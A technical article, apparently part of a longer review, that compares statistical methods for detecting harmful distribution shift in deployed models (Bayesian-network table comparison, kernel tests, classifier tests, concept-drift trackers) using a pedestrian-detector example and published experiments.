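| Dry nights rise from 24% to 60% of images, replacing dry days | 0.344 | 3.08% |
| Wet nights rise from 6% to 10% of images, replacing dry days | 0.013 | 3.80% |

The change to dry nights has a divergence 27 times larger than the change to wet nights, but it is harmless to this detector, while the change to wet nights adds 7 failures per 1,000 images. A small p-value or a large divergence therefore cannot replace an estimate of the error rate. The size of a shift does limit the possible harm, because the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest values of e(x). For the change to wet nights, this limit is 0.04 × 0.18, or 0.72 percentage points, which equals the rise in the table.

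If labels become available, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied their sequential test to a classifier of handwritten digits and set it to raise an alarm if the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Of the image distortions they tried, only shifting the digit sideways or vertically was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. They also tested a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each photograph. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently made the sets miss the correct label more often than the test allowed.

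Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, offer a test that needs no new labels. It works as follows:

1. Train new classifiers to match the deployed model on its training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new inputs.
2. Train others in the same way to disagree on unseen inputs from the original distribution.
3. Raise an alarm if the classifiers manage to disagree significantly more on the new inputs.

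The reasoning is that the training data determine the predictions well for familiar inputs, so models have little room to disagree on them. Ginsberg and colleagues report better detection than existing methods, especially with samples as small as ten. But the deployed model could still be right where models disagree, because disagreement shows only that the training data don't determine the prediction.

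When labels are late, Leest and colleagues' 2026 method estimates performance by reproducing each observed change on older, labelled data. They followed a cancellation-prediction model over twelve weeks in which they had introduced five faults. In week 6, the software failed to match a large share of customers to their profiles, but fixing this would have barely improved the predictions. A fault in how the software recorded payment types mattered more. In week 12, updating out-of-date activity data would have lowered the model's F1 score. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the real cancellation rate nearly doubled, so it cannot replace labels entirely.

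The same idea can divide a loss of accuracy among its causes. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces one mechanism at a time in a causal graph, reweights the training images to match, and estimates how much each replacement lowers a model's performance.

### What to do after an alarm

The easiest response to an alarm is to look at the data. The operator can sort the rows by their contribution to G and inspect new images from the top rows. This often lets the operator tell a real change, such as a rainy month, from a mistake, such as a window that covers only one night.

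The sensors and software are worth checking next, because a fault there needs repair, and adapting the model to faulty data would make the problem permanent. Useful checks include comparing the sensor with an independent source, counting missing readings, and looking for software updates near the date of the change. The checks should cover the parents of the flagged variable as well as the variable itself, as the looped sensor shows.

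If the change is real, reweighting gives a quick estimate of its effect. Each labelled image from the original distribution gets the weight P_use(x)/P_train(x), calculated from the two sets of tables. When P(wet) rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and nothing else changes, wet images get a weight of 1.5 and dry ones 0.875. The pedestrian detector's estimated failure rate then rises from 3.08% to 3.62%. Retraining the model with the same weights can put more emphasis on conditions that have become more common.

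Reweighting relies on P(Y | X) staying the same for the recorded inputs. In Leest and colleagues' music example, its average error in estimating the F-1 score was 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed but 0.16 when the software had failed to match records. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.09 in the second case, so reweighting made the estimate worse. Reweighting also cannot help with conditions absent from the labelled data, such as snow, because there are no labelled images of them to reweight.

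A small number of new labels can check the estimate. If the detector fails on 20% of wet nights, labelling 200 such images would measure that rate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the rate within each row matches the old one, covariate shift is a reasonable explanation. If the rate has changed, the model probably needs retraining on new labelled data. For label shift, adjusting the predicted odds may be enough. In the flu example, the odds of flu in the population have risen by a factor of 4.75. Multiplying a feverish patient's odds by 4.75 raises the probability of flu from 32% to the correct 69%.

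Retraining a neural network changes its hidden features, so the designer must also recalculate the feature formulas, the intervals and the reference tables. Otherwise the new weights would trigger an alarm in the next window.

Until a repair or a retrained model is ready, the operator can restrict use to conditions where the model still works. If a human driver took over on wet nights, which make up 9% of images after the rise in rain, the detector's failure rate on the remaining images would be 2%.

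## What experiments show and how other detectors compare

There is little direct evidence on how well comparing two sets of tables detects shift. Berthier and colleagues, who proposed the method for neural networks, did not test it as a detector. Their experiments used the Bayesian network to generate test images for two small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. The software picked a feature interval that the existing test images rarely reached, then looked for a small change to an image that would move its feature value into that interval. Most of the misclassified images it found came from runs that included the two outer intervals, which lie beyond the range of the training data. This is a reason to count out-of-range values while a network is in use, but the experiments did not measure the rate of true or false alarms.

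### Detecting adversarial images

A 2022 experiment by Alshareef and colleagues comes closest to testing the method. They used two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 99.38% accuracy and one for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) with 81.00% accuracy. They altered 10,000 test images for each classifier with six adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that change an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The correct label stays the same, so the alteration is a kind of covariate shift.

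Each Bayesian network had three features from each of three layers. There were three ways of extracting the features and eight ways of cutting them into 5 or 10 intervals, which makes 24 networks per classifier. The procedure for each network was as follows:

1. Estimate the tables from 20,000 training images.
2. Calculate the probability of each clean test image under those tables, which gives a list of 10,000 numbers.
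3. Do the same for the altered copies.
4. Measure the distance between the two lists, using ten different distances.

Alshareef and colleagues plot three of these distances in the main results. All three showed a difference for every attack except, in some cases, those designed by Carlini and Wagner. The feature extraction method didn't noticeably affect the results, but the choice of intervals did. For example, the Euclidean distance between the lists showed the shift in the photographs when features had five intervals of equal width.

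Part of that last result may come from the scale of the probabilities. If the nine features were independent and each had ten equally filled intervals, every image would have a probability of 10⁻⁹. Even if all 10,000 altered copies had a probability of zero, the Euclidean distance would be only 10⁻⁷. If each feature instead had five equally wide intervals, with 60% of its values in the middle one, about 1% of images would have all nine features in the middle, each with a probability of 0.6⁹, or about 0.01. If the altered copies of these images had a probability of zero, these images alone would produce a distance of 0.1, a million times larger. A distance that ignores scale, such as the cosine distance, gives a fairer comparison between sets of intervals.

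### Why the result does not measure shift detection

The main experiment scored both sets of images under the training model and did not estimate an operational model. This method has different weaknesses from comparing two models. As shown earlier, a score under the training tables can stay the same, or even improve, when the distribution changes.

A more serious problem is that each altered image was a copy of a clean one, and the distances compare the two lists position by position. If the alterations had no effect on the features, every distance would be zero. A distance above zero therefore shows only that some images moved to a different combination of intervals.

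Operational images have no clean originals to pair with. If an operator compared two independent sets of 10,000 images from the same distribution, the probabilities in matching positions would be unrelated, so the correlation distance (one minus the correlation) would be about 1. The values plotted for the attacks on handwritten digits run from 0 to about 1. The "anti-fit" distance is the sum of squared differences between the two lists of probabilities, divided by one list's sum of squared deviations from its own mean. It would be about 2 for the same two sets, but none of the plotted values for the digits reaches 1.6, so an unchanged stream of images would look more shifted than the attacked ones.

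Pairing also makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the score −log P has a standard deviation of 3 across images, and an attack raises it by an average of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the size of the rise. To detect the rise with 80% power at the 5% level, the operator would need 22 pairs of images, compared with about 1,570 images in each of two independent samples.

The paper gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Alshareef's 2023 thesis adds a check that splits a list of perturbed scores in half, and it reports that the distance between the halves is close to zero. The software made that list by repeating the same images ten times with fresh random changes, so the check shows that ten repetitions were enough to average out those changes. It does not measure how much two different samples of images would vary, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. The thesis's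 appendix on the attacks appears to repeat the plots from the 2022 paper, so it does not provide a second experiment.

To test the method directly on the same images, the researcher could take 5,000 clean images as one sample and altered copies of the other 5,000 as the second, estimate both sets of tables and calculate G. With five intervals per feature, the power formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.04 across the whole network. With ten intervals, each row of a later table would have only five images on average, too few for a reliable test. Repeating the test on random splits of the clean images would give the false-alarm rate.

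It would also help to run tests that alter only some of the images, because shifts in practice often affect only part of the data. For small changes, the divergence is proportional to the square of the share of images altered, so altering one image in ten instead of all would cut it about a hundredfold. Natural changes such as fog or blur also need their own tests, because an adversarial attack uses the classifier's own weights to find a damaging change and so may disturb the hidden features more than a natural change of the same size.

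### What happened when the tables were refitted

The 2022 paper did estimate two sets of tables in one experiment, described earlier, which moved one feature's recorded values into neighbouring intervals. Moving a first-layer feature's values changed its own table and the tables of both second-layer features, but had no effect on the third layer. Alshareef and colleagues called this surprising. The thesis attributes it to the structure of the neural network, in which each layer depends only on the one before.

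That explanation doesn't work, because a real change in the first layer would alter the second layer, and so the third. The third-layer tables stayed the same because the software edited one column of recorded data that those tables don't use, and did not rerun the neural network. The zeros would appear with any data, so they are not evidence that a real shift stays local. To test that, a researcher could change the first layer's activations along one feature's direction, run the remaining layers, and re-estimate the tables.

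The sizes of the changes are also hard to interpret without independent samples. The second-layer tables changed by a mean squared error of about 0.008. Suppose each feature has five equally likely intervals, the training tables are exact, and a quarter of the rows in a table have only five images in the window. The expected squared sampling error in those rows is 0.2 × 0.8/5 = 0.032 per entry, which adds 0.008 to the average for the whole table. Chance alone could therefore produce a difference this large.

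The thesis also ranks the nine features of each classifier by how much the image probabilities change when the software moves each feature's values. The ranking depends on the distance used. For the digits, the top feature is in the first layer under the correlation distance, the second layer under the sum of absolute differences, and the third layer under the Jensen-Shannon distance. These rankings therefore give no firm basis for monitoring some features more closely than others.

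### Tracking change with hidden variables

Other researchers have used Bayesian networks to track changes in data that arrive in batches. They call these changes concept drift, but several of their experiments involve changes in P(X).

In *Concept Drift Detection in Discrete Streaming Data Using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Cabañas, Cano and colleagues turn each possible value of a variable into a column of zeros and ones. They then add a hidden (unobserved) variable as a parent of several columns. The software estimates its average in each batch, and a jump in the average suggests a change in those columns.

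The method was tested on 12 simulated batches of 1,000 cases, with two variables, X and Y. One hidden variable summarised three probabilities: P(X = x₂), P(Y = y₂) and P(Y = y₃). Its only significant jump came in batch 9, when P(X = x₂) rose from 0 to 0.5. But the simulation also included two other changes that this hidden variable should have reflected.

| Change between neighbouring batches | Clear jump in the hidden variable | Chi-squared from comparing the two batches directly |
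|---|---|---|
| P(X = x₂) falls from 0.2 to 0 in batch 5 | No | 222 |
| P(Y = y₃) rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in batch 7 | No | 125 |
| P(X = x₂) rises from 0 to 0.5 in batch 9 | Yes | 667 |

The last column is calculated from the simulated probabilities, and the 5% threshold is 3.84. Comparing the tables directly would detect all three changes easily. The hidden variable loses information because it summarises several columns in one number.

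Cabañas and colleagues also applied the method to 494,021 records of connections to a web server, in batches of 1,000. One hidden variable followed the large changes in the types of traffic. The other did not reflect brief spikes in rejected connections. They present this as useful smoothing, which does help when plotting a trend, but a brief spike could be an attack, and a server operator would probably want an alarm. The method has no formal test, so the operator must judge from the plot what counts as a jump.

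In *Modeling Concept Drift in the Context of Discrete Bayesian Networks*, Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues add one hidden variable for each arrow. In their results, each hidden variable amounts to a running estimate of how often each combination of values occurs at the two ends of its arrow. They simulated 15 batches of 1,000 cases from a small burglar-alarm network and, in batches 3, 7 and 12, changed how often the alarm went off without a burglary.

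The estimates jumped in all three batches, but by less each time. The published figures include the peak height of each estimate's probability distribution. For n cases and a probability p, this height is approximately √(n/(2πp(1 − p))), so readers can work out the share of false alarms in each batch.

| Batch | Alarm without burglary, this batch alone | Running estimate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
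| 3 | 11% | 0.6% → 4.1% |
| 7 | 11% | 2.4% → 3.6% |
| 12 | 13% | 2.6% → 3.5% |

Batch 12 had the highest share of false alarms but the smallest jump, because its 1,000 cases were added to 11,000 earlier ones. This is the dilution described earlier for running updates. Estimating a separate operational model from each batch avoids it.

Alsuwat and colleagues also monitor the height of the peak as a measure of uncertainty, but this height grows with the number of cases even if nothing changes. For cases with no burglary and no alarm, it rose from 100 to 142 between the first two batches, which is the factor of √2 expected from doubling the data.

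Their second experiment used a medical network and batches of 2,000 simulated patients. Among other changes, they reported drift in the share of patients who had visited Asia and had tuberculosis. The peak heights imply that the first batch had one such patient and the second had eight. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence given that they monitored four shares across 15 batches. The change was real because they had introduced it themselves, but a correctly calibrated detector might well have missed it.

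Pavlin, de Villiers and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Model Evaluation and Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, add hidden variables to a causal model, use them to estimate which parts a shift has affected, and adjust the model's probabilities during operation without labels. In experiments on synthetic data, this often greatly reduced the harm from a shift. Operators of such a model should keep a fixed copy of the original probability tables, because otherwise the reference would change with the data and slow shifts would go undetected.

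### Relearning the arrows

Some methods let the structure change as well as the probabilities. Nielsen and Nielsen (2008), in *Adapting Bayes Network Structures to Non-stationary Domains*, update only the part of the network that no longer fits. For each new case and each variable, their software calculates a conflict score:

log [P(xᵢ) / P(xᵢ | values of all the other variables)]

The score is normally negative on average, because the other variables help to predict xᵢ. If it rises, the relationships in the network no longer fit the data. The software compares the last k scores with the k before them, using a weighted sum that is high when the scores are rising. It then relearns the arrows around the affected variables from the last k cases and keeps the rest of the network.

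In an example with k = 100, the distribution changed at case 2,725 and the signal to update came shortly before case 2,900. Nielsen and Nielsen report that their slope measure worked better than a t-test or a log-odds ratio in initial experiments. They assume that the distribution changes abruptly and that each change affects only part of the network.

Riso and Guerzoni (2022), in *Concept Drift Estimation with Graphical Models*, learn a new graph for each period. To keep this manageable, they allow only undirected graphs without loops. They estimate the amount of drift from the links that appear or disappear between periods, and ignore the strength of the links.

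The driving example shows how much these choices matter. The results below are calculated from the probabilities, assuming unlimited data. The average conflict score for contrast is −0.078 in training, and the weather and light scores move in the same direction as the contrast score in every row.

| Change | Tables with frozen arrows | Average conflict score for contrast | Relearned links |
|---|---|---|---|
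| Wet weather rises from 20% to 30% | Weather table changes | Falls to −0.087 | No change |
| Rain sensor loops old readings | Contrast table changes | Rises to −0.034 | Link between weather and contrast disappears |
| Rain moves to the night, totals unchanged | No change | Falls to −0.122 | Link between weather and light appears; link between weather and contrast disappears |

Comparing frozen tables misses the third change, and comparing relearned links misses the first. The conflict score rises only for the looped sensor. When rain becomes more common or moves to the night, more images come from wet nights, where weather and light predict contrast well. The average score therefore falls, so a method that flags increases misses both changes.

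Relearning the links detects the third change but describes it poorly. Contrast depends on weather exactly as before. The link between them disappears only because a graph without loops can have at most two links between three variables, and the other two links have become stronger. An operator who sees this result might look for a camera fault that does not exist.

Frozen tables and relearned links therefore work better together than either does alone. The operator can test the frozen tables to decide when to raise an alarm, and occasionally relearn the graph to look for new relationships. Relearning from small windows adds noise, so it needs a threshold set using random splits of the training data.

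### How many images other detectors need

The power formula lets us evaluate table comparison against three common alternatives on the same changes: a separate test on each variable, a test on the counts of all eight combinations, and a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is right more than half the time on images it was not trained on, the distributions differ.

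The next table gives the approximate number of new images needed for 80% power at the 5% level. The first three methods use 10,000 training images, and the first two divide the 5% level among three tests. The classifier uses equal numbers of old and new images, half for learning and half for testing. The calculation assumes it learns the best possible rule.

| Method | Wet weather rises to 30% | Looped rain sensor | Rain moves to the night |
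|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test on each variable | 190 | Never | 41,000 |
| Comparing the tables | 190 | 370 | Never |
| Counting all combinations | 260 | 350 | 65 |
| Classifier of old and new images | 620 | 1,600 | 190 |

For the rise in rain, comparing the tables helps locate the change but needs no fewer images than separate tests to detect it. Comparing the tables also detects the looped sensor, which separate tests miss. When rain moves to the night, separate tests eventually detect the small rise in low contrast, but comparing the tables detects no change.

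Counting all combinations looks like the best general choice here, but only because there are so few. With more variables, chi-squared tests on pairs of variables are a practical compromise, and they did well in Rolke's 2026 simulations.

The classifier needs more images because it uses half of them for training, and because accuracy measures only whether each answer was right. But it can use raw images and needs no graph or intervals. It must also be flexible enough to detect changes in how variables combine. A logistic regression on weather, light and contrast without interaction terms would detect almost no shift when rain moved to the night, because it responds only to differences in the averages of the three variables. Those averages do not differ at all for the looped sensor.

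### Kernel tests

A kernel test also works without a graph. It uses a similarity function, the kernel, and compares the average similarity of inputs within each dataset with the average similarity between the two datasets:

distance² = average(old, old) + average(new, new) − 2 × average(old, new)

The distance is zero if the distributions are equal. For many kernels, it is positive whenever they differ, so a test based on it can in principle detect every change in the driving example. How easily it does so depends on the kernel.

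For the three driving variables, let the similarity of two images be r to the power of the number of variables on which they differ, with r between 0 and 1. If each variable is coded as −1 or 1, the squared distance becomes a sum over all groups of variables. Each group adds the squared change in the average of its variables' product, multiplied by a weight. A group of s variables has the weight

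[(1 + r)/2]^(3 − s) × [(1 − r)/2]^s

With r = 0.8, the weight is 0.081 for a single variable, 0.009 for a pair and 0.001 for all three. A change in one variable's average therefore counts nine times as much as an equal change in the relationship between two. With r = 0.2, the weights are 0.144, 0.096 and 0.064, which are much closer together.

| Change | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Squared kernel distance, r = 0.8 | Squared kernel distance, r = 0.2 |
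|---|---|---|---|
| Wet weather rises to 30% | 0.028 | 0.0035 | 0.0084 |
| Looped rain sensor | 0.021 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
| Rain moves to the night | 0.112 | 0.0014 | 0.0160 |

Distances in different columns are not comparable, because chance variation also depends on the kernel. But when r = 0.8, the distance for the rise in rain is about 25 times the distance for the looped sensor, although the two divergences are similar. When r = 0.2, it is less than six times as large. An operator who uses a kernel test should therefore try it on simulated changes in the relationships between variables as well as in single variables, and choose the kernel before looking at the operational data.

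Like other joint tests, a kernel test also does not show which variable changed.

### Comparisons on images

The comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, first released in 2018, is still a useful baseline for images. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same datasets as Alshareef and colleagues, with samples of 10 to 10,000 images. They also varied the share of affected images, including adversarial ones. The best method overall took the outputs of a trained classifier, tested each output separately and corrected for the number of tests. It did better than reducing the images with PCA. Separate tests worked about as well as joint ones.

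This is a demanding standard for a Bayesian network of hidden features. A ten-class model has ten outputs, each with its own test, while a network with nine features and five intervals has 3,012 free probabilities. Neither Berthier and colleagues nor Alshareef and colleagues compared their method with tests on the outputs. Until someone does, an operator who needs only an alarm for an image classifier has good reason to start by testing the outputs. The tables of hidden features may still help when the relationship between features changes but the outputs stay much the same.

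In the 2026 study *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, joint tests caught changes that per-variable measures missed. The study changed how inputs relate to outcomes but left each input's own distribution the same. The finding is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' results, because most of the changes they tested, such as added noise or rotated images, alter individual outputs.

Some monitors check one input at a time. One, for example, builds a graph of the activations for each image, with neurons as nodes and stronger links where more signal passes between them, and compares it with the graphs typical of training images. This kind of monitor can flag a strange image without waiting to collect a window of inputs, but it is poorly suited to detecting changes in how often familiar images occur. If the share of images showing wet weather rises from 20% to 30%, each wet image still looks like the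 wet images in the training data, so only a comparison of groups of images can reveal the rise.

### When each method is preferable

The choice depends on what the operator expects to change and on what the alarm is for.

| Situation | Preferable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate number of measured attributes, with arrows that experts trust, and a need to find the cause | Comparing tables with frozen arrows | Misses new relationships between unconnected variables |
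| Many inputs and a need for a quick first check | Separate test on each input, with a correction | Misses changes that affect only relationships |
| Three or four variables with few values each | Counting all combinations | Impractical with more variables |
| Relationships between pairs that the graph may leave out | Chi-squared tests on pairs, with few intervals | Misses changes that involve only three or more variables together |
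| An image classifier and a need only for an alarm | Separate tests on the classifier's outputs | Misses changes that leave the outputs the same |
| Complex inputs, plenty of data and no reliable graph | Classifier of old and new inputs | Needs more data and a sufficiently flexible classifier |
| Complex inputs that have a good measure of similarity | Kernel test | Depends on the kernel and does not locate the change |
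| New or vanished relationships are the main concern | Relearning the arrows in each period | Noisy in small windows, and can miss changes in frequency |
| A long stream of data and a need to plot trends | Hidden variables that summarise each batch | Smooths over brief changes and has no built-in threshold |
| Single strange inputs need an immediate response | Scoring each input under the training model or by its activations | Can miss changes in how often familiar inputs occur |
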